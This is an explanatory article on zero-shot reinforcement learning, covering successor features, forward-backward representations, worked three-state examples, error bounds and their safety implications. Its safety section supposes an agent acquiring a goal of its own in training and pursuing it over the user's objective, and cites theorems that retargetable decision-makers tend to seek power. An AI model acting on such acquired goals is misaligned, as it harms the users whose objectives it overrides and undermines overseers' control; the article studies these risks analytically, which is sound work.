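# Agents that receive their objective after training: how zero-shot reinforcement learning works and what it means for safety

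## What does it mean to give an agent its objective after training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. Developers usually decide what to reward before training begins. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, they first train the agent without giving it a task. Someone can then give it an objective, which it pursues immediately, without further training. The two main methods are successor features, which date from 2017, and forward-backward representations, which date from 2021. By 2025, researchers were running a forward-backward agent on a physical humanoid robot.

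When an agent receives its objective matters for safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns goals that systems acquire in training without anyone intending it. An agent that receives its objective after training seems at first to have no such goals, in which case the danger would come mostly from whoever writes the objective. Judging whether this is right requires some basic concepts.

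### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats the world as a set of states, each a description of the situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to a next state, either with certainty or by chance. A reward function assigns each state a number, the reward, which the agent is to accumulate over time. For a walking robot, the reward might be its forward speed; for a chess program, it might be 1 in a won position and 0 everywhere else. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines the aim of training as finding a policy that maximizes the expected cumulative discounted reward.

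"Discounted" means that later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% of its full value, and a reward ten steps later counts for about 35%. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the agent runs forever. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The Q-value is the total discounted reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

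A simple example is the three-state world that *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) uses as a test case because every correct answer in it can be calculated exactly. The agent starts in state s0. Action a0 keeps it in s0, action a1 takes it to s1 and action a2 takes it to s2, always with certainty. Once in s1 or s2, the agent stays there whatever it does. In this example, the reward at each step is that of the state the agent enters, as in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022), and the discount is 0.9.

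Suppose the reward is 1 in s1 and 0 in the other two states. Action a1 then earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10, and a2 earns 0. The value of a0 depends on what the agent does next, which is why a Q-value has to be defined for a particular policy. If the agent waits one step and then goes to s1, it gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it waits forever, it gets 0. The table gives the Q-values in s0 for four reward functions, assuming the agent acts as well as possible after its first action.

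| Reward of s0, s1, s2 | Q-value of a0 | Q-value of a1 | Q-value of a2 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | a1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 27 | 20 | 30 | a2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | a0 |
| 0, −1, −2 | 0 | −10 | −20 | a0 |

In the second row, waiting a step (27) is better than going to s1 (20), even though s0 itself is worth nothing. Waiting delays the agent only slightly, but going to s1 permanently prevents it from reaching s2.

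Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on one row of this table. The agent tries its actions, collects the rewards and settles on, say, a1. If its owner later wants it in s2, training has to start again. The value of 10 that the agent learned for a1 combines where a1 leads with what s1 is worth, and the two can't be separated from the number alone. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) names this dependence on a single reward function as the main obstacle to moving an agent to new objectives.

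### Training first, objective afterwards

The rewards change from one row of the table to the next, but the effects of the actions do not. An agent can learn those effects without any rewards, from records of the form "in s0, took a1, arrived in s1". Zero-shot reinforcement learning is based on this idea. As Touati and colleagues define the problem, the agent sees only such reward-free records of one environment during training and builds a compact representation from them. When it is then given a reward function, it must immediately produce a good policy from that representation by elementary computations, without planning or further learning. Ideally, the policy does about as well as one that an ordinary agent would learn from the same records with the rewards included.

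A simple solution, which Touati and colleagues also point out, is to list all possible reward functions up to some precision, learn the best policy for each in advance, and look up the right one when the objective is given. This works in the three-state world, where the best policy is always to stay in s0, go to s1 or go to s2, so storing three policies is enough. But with a hundred states and three actions in each, the number of possible policies has 48 digits. A practical method has to exploit the overlap between tasks. For example, an agent that can get from A to B and from B to C has most of what it needs to get from A to C. Successor features and forward-backward representations both exploit this overlap by predicting, in condensed form, what the agent will encounter under many different policies. Training then produces a policy that was trained without a fixed task (an objective-agnostic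 policy) and takes the objective as an input alongside the state.

The user is whoever supplies that input, whether or not they are entitled to. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Motivo, a simulated humanoid that accepts an objective as a reward function, a goal state or a demonstration. The paper calls it a behavioral foundation model, meaning a pretrained controller that users can prompt much as they prompt a language model. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, with the same three kinds of prompt.

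In the three-state world, a reward function, a goal state and a demonstration can all express the same request. The reward function would be the list 0, 1, 0, or a handful of states with a reward attached to each. The goal state would be s1, which is shorthand for a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The demonstration would be a recording of another agent's path, such as s0, s1, s1, s1. One simple method that Tirinzoni and colleagues use treats a state as more rewarding the more often it appears in the recording, at least when the training data cover all states evenly, so the agent again takes a1. In each case, a short calculation called task inference compresses the objective into a list of numbers, the task vector, which selects the policy without changing the trained network.

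*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) uses "zero-shot" more broadly, to cover new environments as well as new tasks. The agents described above meet a new task in an environment they already have data on, which is much easier. Touati and colleagues add that an agent that receives its reward as graded sample states is, strictly speaking, "few-shot".

Training "without rewards" means training without the user's rewards. Di Ventura and colleagues separate methods that use no reward signal from "pseudo reward-free" ones, which train the agent on made-up reward functions. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) describes an agent of the second kind, which trains on a large set of random reward functions and then infers a new one from a few graded samples. Developers may also add their own rewards, so an agent can have preferences they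 chose even before it has a task. Li and colleagues, for example, penalized their robot during training for undesirable behavior such as driving a joint to its limit, which can damage the hardware.

### Other systems that take instructions

Goal-conditioned agents are the most similar to agents that receive their objective after training. They also receive a command at the time of use, but their developers decide before training which commands are possible and how to score each one. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, for example, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 512 goals in a survival game, from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. In most benchmarks, a goal is a single target state. That suits a request to reach a certain spot, but it fits poorly with "wash up the dishes", which many different states would satisfy.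 It also can't express an objective that gives reward along the way, such as fetching an object while keeping clear of a certain area. Di Ventura and colleagues, however, class goal-conditioned learning as a special case of zero-shot learning in which every task is to reach a state.

Planners with a world model instead search for actions after they receive the goal. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A network learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards, to predict what each action will lead to. The user then supplies a picture of the goal. The planner draws random sequences of actions, predicts where each would end, scores each by its distance from the goal in the network's internal representation, and draws new sequences close to the best ones. It carries out the best sequence it finds, then plans again from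 wherever it has arrived. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, replaced the picture with a sentence, and their planner solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with instructions it had not seen before. Such planners get their objective after training, but Di Ventura and colleagues exclude them from zero-shot learning because the search puts together behavior that the trained network did not already contain. The search also takes time. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) reports planning 1.9 to 16.5 times faster after replacing it with a network that outputs the actions directly.

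Zero-shot agents are most often compared to language models. Zheng and colleagues liken a reward given to a behavioral foundation model to the examples in a language model's prompt, since both change what the system does without changing the network. But a reward function defines exactly what the agent is to maximize, and one can check the resulting policy against it. A text prompt has no such fixed meaning, because its effect depends on what the model learned from its training text and from later training in which developers rewarded some answers over others. That training gives a language model tendencies of its own, which affect how it responds to every request. Each finding about language models therefore needs a supporting argument before it is applied to zero-shot agents.

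### Two meanings of "retargetable"

People naturally call such an agent retargetable, because the user can change its objective at the time of use without retraining it. In the safety literature, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the word differently, applying it to procedures that take in a parameter and produce an outcome. A whole training run can be such a procedure, with the reward function as the parameter and the trained policy as the outcome. In the paper's simplest definition, a procedure is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if one fixed reshuffling of the parameter's entries turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B.

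Ordinary reinforcement learning in the three-state world meets this definition. Swapping the rewards of s1 and s2 and training again produces an agent that goes to s2 instead of s1. But each trained agent goes to only one state and no user can redirect it, so the training procedure is retargetable while the agents are not. The definition even includes a procedure that can't be steered because it ignores its parameter and picks an outcome at random, provided that B contains more of the possible outcomes than A.

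It helps to reserve "retargetable agent" for a trained agent that accepts new objectives, and to use "retargetable procedure" for what Turner and Tadepalli define. A zero-shot agent may be both, because once its network is frozen, the agent is itself a procedure that turns a parameter, the objective, into behavior. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems are therefore relevant to zero-shot agents, although a particular agent may not meet their conditions.

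### Three sources of harm

Suppose people get hurt in state s2. The agent takes a2 and cannot go back. Someone who sees only the agent's action cannot tell what went wrong, because at least three different faults lead to the same action.

The agent may have acquired a goal of its own. If so, it went to s2 when the user asked for s1 because training had left it with a tendency to go there that the objective did not override. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward modifies a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those it trained on. They had ordinary agents in mind, so applying the point to agents that train without a task is an argument rather than a finding. A single wrong move would not show that the agent has its own goal, since inaccurate Q-values could also lead it to take a2.

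The objective may also contain a mistake. Perhaps the user wanted s1 but entered the rewards in the wrong order, or rewarded a sensor reading that happens to be highest in s2. In both cases the agent correctly pursued the rewards it was given, and a more capable agent would have done so more reliably.

The user may also have wanted s2 all along. In that case, the agent works as designed and the objective matches the user's harmful intent, so neither better training nor a more careful reward function would have protected anyone. Protection has to come from restricting who may set the objective or limiting what the agent can do under any objective.

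## How do successor features carry an agent from one reward to another?

To separate where an action leads from what those places are worth, an agent needs to predict which states it will visit without including their rewards. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced such a prediction, the successor representation. It describes each state by the states that will follow it under a given policy, with later visits counting for less. Dayan wanted to help agents generalize by giving similar descriptions to states that lead to similar states, and researchers later used the method to handle changing rewards.

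In the three-state world, the policy "go to s1" takes a1 whenever the agent is in s0. If the agent starts with a1, it enters s1 at once and stays there, for a total of 10 discounted visits to s1. If it starts with a0, it visits s0 once and then makes 0.9 × 10 = 9 discounted visits to s1. The table gives these counts for "go to s1" and for a similar policy, "go to s2".

| First action in s0 | Visits to s0, s1, s2 under "go to s1" | Visits to s0, s1, s2 under "go to s2" |
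|---|---|---|
| a0 | 1, 9, 0 | 1, 0, 9 |
| a1 | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 0 |
| a2 | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 |

Multiplying the visits to each state by that state's reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. With rewards of 0, 1 and 0, starting with a0 and then following "go to s1" is worth 1 × 0 + 9 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 9.

This works because the total reward is a sum over time steps, and one can group its terms by state. Each visit to s1 adds the reward of s1, discounted for that step, so all the visits together add the reward of s1 times the discounted number of visits. If chance plays a part, the expected number of visits replaces the actual number. The value of a fixed policy is therefore linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the value, and adding two reward functions adds their values. The best achievable value is not linear, because a new reward function may call for a different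 policy.

### From states to features

A large world has too many states for such a list. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a smaller set of features. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a step, such as whether the agent has just picked up an object. The designer chooses the features, written φ, and an objective becomes a list of weights w, one for each feature. The reward for a step is the sum of its features times their weights:

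reward = φ · w

The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of the same features when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Grouping the terms by feature instead of by state gives

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

If each state has its own feature, which equals 1 when the agent enters that state and 0 otherwise, then ψ is the table of visits above.

*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a commute. One route to the office has a length of 4 and passes a café with coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. On a day when the commuter gives distance a weight of −1.5, coffee 1 and food 0, the route is worth −6 + 3 = −3. On a hungry day, the weight on food rises to 1, which raises the route's value to 2. The commuter can calculate this without walking the route again, because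 the three numbers that describe it haven't changed.

An agent can learn successor features with any method that learns Q-values, using each feature in place of the reward. The successor features of an action equal the features of the next step plus the discounted successor features from there on, so each recorded step slightly corrects the current estimate. The agent needs the user's reward only at the end, to find the task vector w. Jeen describes this task inference as a linear regression when the user grades some sample states. The agent looks for the weights whose predicted rewards come closest to the grades.

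*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) names fixed dynamics and a single decision maker as two premises of this method. Successor features prepare an agent for new rewards, but not for changes in the environment's dynamics. If someone blocked the way from s0 to s1, for example, the stored 10 visits would be wrong under every objective.

### Choosing between stored policies at every step

The formula gives the value of policies the agent already has, but it doesn't produce the best policy for a new reward. The agent can evaluate every stored policy and follow the best one throughout. This works well for rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5, since "go to s1" is worth 10 and "go to s2" only 5. But for rewards of 1, 0 and 0, both policies are worth 0 from s0, because both leave it immediately.

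Barreto and colleagues proposed a method called generalized policy improvement. In each state, the agent calculates the Q-value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest Q-value under any of them.

| Reward of s0, s1, s2 | Q-values of a0, a1, a2 under "go to s1" | Q-values of a0, a1, a2 under "go to s2" | Action chosen | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0.5 | 9, 10, 5 | 4.5, 10, 5 | a1 | 10 |
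| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | a0 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 5 | 5.5, 0, 5 | a0 | 10 |

In the second row, a0 has a Q-value of only 1, because that value is calculated for an agent that waits one step and then leaves. But after waiting, the agent is back in s0, where it makes the same comparison and waits again. It never leaves, and it earns 10. Neither stored policy takes a0 in s0, so someone who watched each separately would never see the agent wait.

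The third row shows why a second policy can help even if the agent never follows it to the end. If the agent had stored only "go to s1", it would value waiting at 1 and a2 at 5, so it would go to s2. Adding "go to s2" raises the value of waiting to 5.5, which is enough to keep the agent in s0. These two policies suffice for every possible reward function in this world. If m is the higher of the rewards in s1 and s2, leaving is worth 10m and waiting is worth the reward of s0 plus 9m. The agent therefore waits when s0 has the highest reward and otherwise goes to the better of the other two states.

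### What the theorem guarantees

Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the stored Q-values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. Suppose the agent may switch policies once, after its next step. It can always keep the policy it was following, so the chance to switch can't lower its value. The same reasoning applies to a second switch one step later, and to every later one. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, waiting once before leaving earns 1, waiting twice earns 1.9 and waiting three times earns 2.71. As the number of waits grows, the total approaches 10, the value of choosing again at every step.

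In practice the Q-values are estimates. If none of them is off by more than ε, the combined policy is worth at least

the best stored Q-value − 2ε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount. One action may look better than it is by ε and another worse by ε, so a single choice can cost up to 2ε. The mistake can recur at every step, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the discounted costs. With a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.1 could cost up to 2. Errors in the successor features and in the weights both count towards ε.

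Doing no worse than the stored policies is a weak promise if those policies are poor, as Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, point out. A further theorem by Barreto and colleagues compares the agent with the best possible policy instead. Suppose each stored policy is the best one for some earlier task. The loss on a new task is then at most

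2 / (1 − γ) × (φmax × distance to the nearest earlier task + ε)

The distance is the ordinary geometric distance between the two lists of weights, and φmax is the greatest length of a feature list. The theorem reflects the sensible idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one, but its numerical guarantee can be very loose. For example, the weights 0, 1, 0.5 are 0.5 away from 0, 1, 0, for which "go to s1" is the best policy. Even with exact Q-values, the theorem allows a loss of 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is everything the agent could earn, although the actual loss is zero.

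### A test with 250 tasks

In their main experiment, Barreto and colleagues placed a simulated agent in four connected rooms with 12 objects of three classes. The agent had to reach a goal region in the farthest room while picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The goal was always worth 1, but every 20,000 steps they drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class of object. Each of the 30 runs covered 250 such tasks.

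They compared three agents. One used Q-learning, a standard method that learns Q-values by trial and error, and started from scratch on each task. Another stored its old policies and sometimes followed one while learning a new one. The third used successor features and generalized policy improvement. On average, the agent that reused whole policies collected about twice as much reward as the Q-learning agent, and the successor-feature agent collected more than twice as much as the agent that reused whole policies.

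To find out where the advantage came from, the researchers switched off generalized policy improvement and kept the successor features. The agent still had a head start over the one that reused whole policies, but the two eventually performed equally well, so the lasting gain came from combining policies. Stored predictions helped the agent with new objectives, but it also observed rewards and kept learning throughout each task. The experiment was therefore not zero-shot, and it does not show that stored predictions can replace learning about a new objective.

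### One network for many policies

Combining policies can't produce every useful behavior. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto et al., 2018) gives the example of a traveler who likes both coffee and food. The traveler can go straight to the best café or the best restaurant, or accept a small penalty to explore the town and find places that offer both. Suppose the stored policies are "get the best coffee" and "get the best food". Under either policy, exploring only delays a visit to the same café or restaurant, so the agent always rates it as worse than going straight there. With weights of 0.71 on both coffee and food, the agent gets a reward of 0.71, although a place that balances the two would give 1, minus the penalty for exploring.

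Borsa and colleagues' universal successor features replace the separate stored policies with one network. The network takes a state s, an action a and a list of numbers z, which identifies a policy by the objective weights for which it is best. It outputs that policy's successor features, ψ(s, a, z), and the policy's Q-value for an objective with weights w is ψ(s, a, z) · w. Because z and w are separate, the agent can evaluate a policy meant for one objective under another. It can also set z equal to w to select the network's estimate of the best policy for a new objective, even one not included in training.

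A record of a step and its features doesn't depend on any particular objective, so training can use the same record to improve the network's predictions for many values of z, including values whose policies the agent has never carried out. In the traveler example, the researchers collected data on only two tasks, pure coffee and pure food, but trained the network on randomly drawn values of z. It soon came close to the best possible result on about 50 mixtures of the two.

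Setting z equal to w removes the distance to the nearest earlier task from the error bound, but it may increase ε, because the network may be wrong about a policy it has had little training on. Borsa and colleagues saw this in a simulated 3D room with four types of object. They trained an agent on four tasks, each of which rewarded one type, then froze it and tested it on new combinations, some with negative rewards. The frozen agent did well. However, combining the four training policies worked better than using only the network's policy for the new task, and adding that policy to the combination sometimes made the results worse. When the researchers trained the network on a wider range of z, using the new policy alone worked almost as well as combining the training policies.

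Another approach is to choose the stored policies more carefully. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, give an algorithm that chooses training tasks so that the resulting set contains an optimal policy for every non-negative weighting of the features. They prove that generalized policy improvement over this set is optimal for all of those weightings. Alver and Precup show that as many policies as features can be enough, but under narrower conditions. Actions must have deterministic outcomes, and the agent must be able to collect each feature without the others. They also measure performance by total undiscounted reward, which doesn't penalize an agent for being slow.

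### The features decide what a user can ask for

Better policies don't help with an objective that the features can't express. Suppose the designer of the three-state world provides only two features, "in s0" and "not in s0". A user who wants the agent in s1 supplies the rewards 0, 1 and 0. No weights reproduce these rewards, because s1 and s2 have identical features. If the regression counts all three states equally, it fits rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the agent rates a1 and a2 equally. If people get hurt in s2, the user can't tell the agent to go to s1 but avoid s2. A feature for s2 would solve this, and developers could also use it to limit visits to s2 under any objective.

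Features can in principle express any reward function, since a designer can make the reward itself a feature. But the designer has to do so before training, which means anticipating the objective. Barreto and colleagues anticipated the objectives in a second experiment, which used a simulated robot arm and 12 target positions. They trained the arm on four targets, and it also improved on the other eight. But they had based its features on the distances to all 12, so the features could already express the eight test tasks.

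*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extended the guarantee to rewards that the features express only approximately. This adds a term to the bound on the loss, which is the largest gap on any step between the true reward and its approximation, also multiplied by 2 / (1 − γ). In the example above, the gap is 0.5 and the term is 10, which is exactly what the agent loses if it happens to choose s2.

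The same researchers tested the effect in a 3D room with four types of object, using features that forced the third and fourth types to have the same reward. They then gave the agent tasks in which the two rewards differed. Performance fell on some of these tasks, but usually not by much. This is reassuring about average reward but less so about safety, because a small average loss can include a serious failure if the agent confuses a harmless object with a dangerous one.

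An agent may be unable to carry out an objective even if its features can express it. Barreto and colleagues point out that one could replace the four positive training rewards in such a room with negative ones and still express all the same objectives. But the best policy in every training task would then be to stand still, and an agent combining those four policies would have little information about how to collect anything.

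*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists two main limits of successor features: predefined features may miss important aspects of the environment, and successor features alone don't yield the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. Later methods, including forward-backward representations, learn features from data because choosing them by hand also becomes impractical in realistic settings, as *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) argues.

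## How do forward-backward representations turn a reward into a policy?

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the forward-backward (FB) representation, which avoids the need to choose features by hand. It uses the older idea of predicting visits to the states themselves, and the agent learns from its data how to compress those predictions.

Forward-backward representations compress the successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of future visits to each state under a given policy. In the three-state world, this is the table of visits to s0, s1 and s2. Where positions are continuous, an agent hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so the successor measure gives the discounted time it spends in each region.

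### Splitting the successor measure into two functions

Touati and Ollivier replace the table with two neural networks. The forward network F takes a state s, an action a and a task vector z, and returns a list of d numbers. The backward network B takes a state x and also returns d numbers. Roughly, F describes where the agent goes from s, and B describes the ways of getting to x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the prediction:

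expected visits to x = F(s, a, z) · B(x) × ρ(x)

Here ρ(x) is x's share of the training data, so F · B measures how often the agent will visit x relative to how common x is in the data. F takes the task vector z as an input because future visits depend on the policy, which z selects. B is the same for every policy.

In the 2021 paper, B takes a state-action pair, and the count of visits starts with the current pair. Touati and colleagues later defined B on states alone and started the count at the next state, as in the three-state example.

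### From a reward to a task vector, and from there to a policy

The Q-value is still the sum of visits times rewards. With the prediction above in place of the visits, it becomes

Q(s, a) = sum over x of F(s, a, z) · B(x) × ρ(x) × r(x)

F doesn't depend on x, so one can take it out of the sum. What remains depends only on the reward function and the data. It is the average of reward times B over the training data, and this is the task vector for the reward function r:

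z_r = average of r(x) B(x)

The value of policy z under the reward function r is therefore F(s, a, z) · z_r, just as it was ψ · w for successor features.

To find the best policy rather than just evaluate existing ones, Touati and Ollivier label each policy with the task it is meant for, an idea they take from Borsa and colleagues. They define policy z as the one that, in each state s, takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When a user supplies a reward function r, the agent calculates z_r and follows policy z_r.

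If the factorization is exact, this policy is optimal. F(s, a, z_r) · z_r is then the true Q-value of policy z_r under r, and the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Changing one action and then following the same policy again therefore can't earn more reward. Two changes in a row can't help either, because the second gains nothing, and without it only the first is left, which also gains nothing. The same reasoning applies to any number of changes, so no other policy can do better.

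With rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, for example, the policy "go to s2" fails this test. Under that policy, going to s2 immediately is worth 5, but waiting one step first is worth 5.5. The policy "stay in s0" passes, since staying is worth 10 and the alternatives are worth 0 and 5. This reward function can select only "stay in s0".

We can write out F and B in full for the three-state world. Suppose each state makes up a third of the data and B has one dimension per state, so B(s0) = (1, 0, 0), B(s1) = (0, 1, 0) and B(s2) = (0, 0, 1). Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 then give z = (0, 1/3, 1/6). The best policy for these rewards is "go to s1". F has to contain the visits under that policy divided by each state's share of the data, which multiplies them by 3.

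| First action in s0 | Visits to s0, s1, s2 | F(s0, a, z) | F · z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 1, 9, 0 | 3, 27, 0 | 9 |
| a1 | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 30, 0 | 10 |
| a2 | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 30 | 5 |

The agent takes a1, and all three Q-values are correct. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, the task vector is (1/3, 0, 1/6) and the policy is "stay in s0". F for a0 therefore changes to (30, 0, 0), which gives waiting a value of 10, compared with 5.5 under generalized policy improvement.

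The definition is circular because F has to predict visits under a policy that F itself defines. Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact solution still exists in any finite world if the dimension d is at least the number of state-action pairs. If B depends only on the state, the same construction needs only one dimension per state, as in the example. With fewer dimensions, the agent may optimize only an approximation of the requested reward.

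Exact solutions are never unique, because rotating every F, every B and every task vector z in the same way leaves all the predictions unchanged. Two agents that behave identically can therefore use different task vectors for the same objective, and a single number within z has no fixed meaning. Someone who intercepts a task vector can't tell which objective it encodes without that agent's B.

FB is closely related to an older method, successor features. Touati and colleagues showed that an exact F contains the successor features of a rescaled B, so in effect the agent learns its features and its predictions about them together. Learning features for the older method can fail because all-zero features have all-zero successor features, which satisfy the equations perfectly but are useless. FB avoids this problem because setting F and B to zero would falsely predict that the agent never visits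 any state.

### Training without rewards

As with successor features, each recorded step corrects the current estimate. The number of visits to x after an action is 1 if the action leads to x and 0 otherwise, plus the discounted number of visits from the next state on.

One could train the networks by drawing a recorded step and a random state x, and checking whether the step led to x. But in a large world it almost never would, so the agent would learn very little from each comparison. The FB training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, avoids this problem. In the form that Touati and colleagues use, it is

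average of [F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(x)]² − 2 × average of F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

In the step recorded in the data, the agent took action a in state s and arrived in s′. The state x is drawn from the data independently of that step. The action a′ is the one policy z would take in s′, and γ is the discount. The bars mark older copies of the two networks, which slowly follow the current ones and keep the target of each correction fixed while the correction takes place.

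The squared term pulls the prediction for a random state x towards the discounted prediction from one step later. Networks that always output zero would minimise this term, so the subtracted term lowers the loss when the prediction for s′, the state the agent entered, is high. This accounts for the one visit that the step itself produced. The networks can learn from every recorded step because each one has a next state.

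In the three-state world, the two parts of the loss add up to a total that is lowest at the correct prediction. Let m be the predicted F · B for s0, given the step "in s0, took a0, arrived in s0" and the policy "go to s1". Under this policy the agent will not return to s0, and s0 makes up a third of the data, so m contributes m²/3 − 2m to the loss, which is lowest at m = 3. Multiplying 3 by the data share of 1/3 gives one visit, which is correct.

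Neither part requires knowing ρ, because states drawn from the data are already weighted by it. Touati and Ollivier add a further loss that keeps the entries of B at a standard scale and uncorrelated. Otherwise, F could keep growing and B shrinking without changing any prediction. In the three-state example, the added loss would multiply B by √3 and divide F by √3, leaving the Q-values unchanged.

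If there are only a few possible actions, the agent can compute F · z for each and choose the action with the highest value. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, Touati and colleagues train a third network to output that action. This network may miss the best action even if F and B are accurate.

Touati and Ollivier note that developers can't observe the true loss during this kind of training. The loss formula omits a constant that developers can't calculate from the data, and the target changes as the networks learn. Developers therefore can't tell from the training curve how accurate F and B are, which is a separate problem from whether training converges.

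### Where the task vectors come from

The loss requires a task vector z for each recorded step, but no task has been specified during training, so Touati and Ollivier draw z at random. They choose its direction uniformly and its length from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution that produces very large values fairly often, so that training covers both short and long vectors. Before passing z to F, they shrink it to a bounded length, which does little harm because doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. As with universal successor features, each recorded step can be reused with any number of task vectors.

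Touati and colleagues draw half of the task vectors uniformly from a sphere. For the other half, they pick random states from the data and use each state's B, the task vector for reaching that state.

Once B has the standard scale, every z is the task vector of the reward function B(x) · z, so drawing a random z amounts to drawing a reward function that nobody has written down. For this reason, Di Ventura and colleagues class FB as pseudo reward-free. The way developers draw z is therefore part of the agent's reward prior, the distribution of objectives for which training implicitly prepares it. Touati and Ollivier suggest that developers who know roughly what users will want could draw the corresponding task vectors instead of random ones. Developers could presumably also leave out objectives they don't want the agent to handle well, but the network might still generalize to those.

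### How far an imperfect agent can be from optimal

In practice, F · B only approximates the successor measure. Touati and Ollivier's error bound starts from the gap between F(s, a, z_r) · B(x) and its correct value, averaged over the states x in the training data. If this average is at most e for every starting state and action, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

3e × largest reward / (1 − γ)

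where "largest reward" ignores the sign. In a finite world, e has a simple interpretation: it is the total error in the predicted discounted visits, added up over all states.

The factor of 3 comes from adding two errors. First, the agent's estimated Q-values differ from the true Q-values of its policy by at most e times the largest reward. Second, the estimates are the optimal Q-values for a reward function that differs from the requested one by at most 2e times the largest reward at any step. Over time, this second difference adds up to at most 2e / (1 − γ) times the largest reward. Adding the first error gives a total of at most 3e / (1 − γ) times the largest reward.

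The strength of the bound depends heavily on the discount. With a discount of 0.9, the agent makes 10 discounted visits in total. If F · B gets 1% of them wrong, e is 0.1, and with rewards between 0 and 1 the agent could lose up to 3 of a possible 10. With a discount of 0.99, there are 100 discounted visits, and a 1% error makes e equal to 1. The bound then allows a loss of 300, but the agent can't earn more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. An agent that plans far ahead therefore needs much more accurate predictions for the theorem to guarantee anything about its behavior.

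Di Ventura and colleagues split the error into the part that even the best F and B of size d would leave and the part due to imperfect learning. They calculated both exactly in a maze with 104 states. As they increased d, the error from limited size fell, but the error from learning grew.

The theorem also assumes that the training data cover every part of the environment the agent can reach. If no recorded step enters s2, then ρ(s2) is 0 and the reward of s2 drops out of the average. Rewards of 0, 1 and 5 then produce the same task vector as rewards of 0, 1 and −5. A large penalty on s2 would therefore have no effect on the agent, and the user who assigned it would get no warning.

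### Ways to specify an objective

A user who can write down a reward function only has to average r(x) B(x) over stored training states to get the task vector. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) lists a goal state and a single demonstration as alternatives to a reward function. Users can also combine goals and add penalties. These requests give the following task vectors in the three-state world with uniform data.

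| Request | Task vector | Action in s0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards 0, 1, 0.5 | (0, 1/3, 1/6) | a1 |
| Reach s1 | B(s1) = (0, 1, 0) | a1 |
| Reach s1 or s2 | B(s1) + B(s2) = (0, 1, 1) | a1 or a2 |
| Reach s1, avoid s2 | B(s1) − 2B(s2) = (0, 1, −2) | a1 |
| Imitate the path s0, s1, s1, s1 | average of B = (1/4, 3/4, 0) | a1 |

If the user can only grade individual states, the agent averages grade times B over those states. This is correct only if the graded states are distributed like the training data. Suppose the true rewards for s0, s1 and s2 are 0, 1 and 0.5, and the user grades s0 once, s1 twice and s2 seven times. The average is (0, 0.2, 0.35), and the agent goes to s2 because its many moderate grades outweigh the few high ones for s1. Touati and Ollivier correct for this by first fitting the grades with linear regression on B, then averaging fitted reward times B over the training distribution.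 This recovers the correct task vector in the example.

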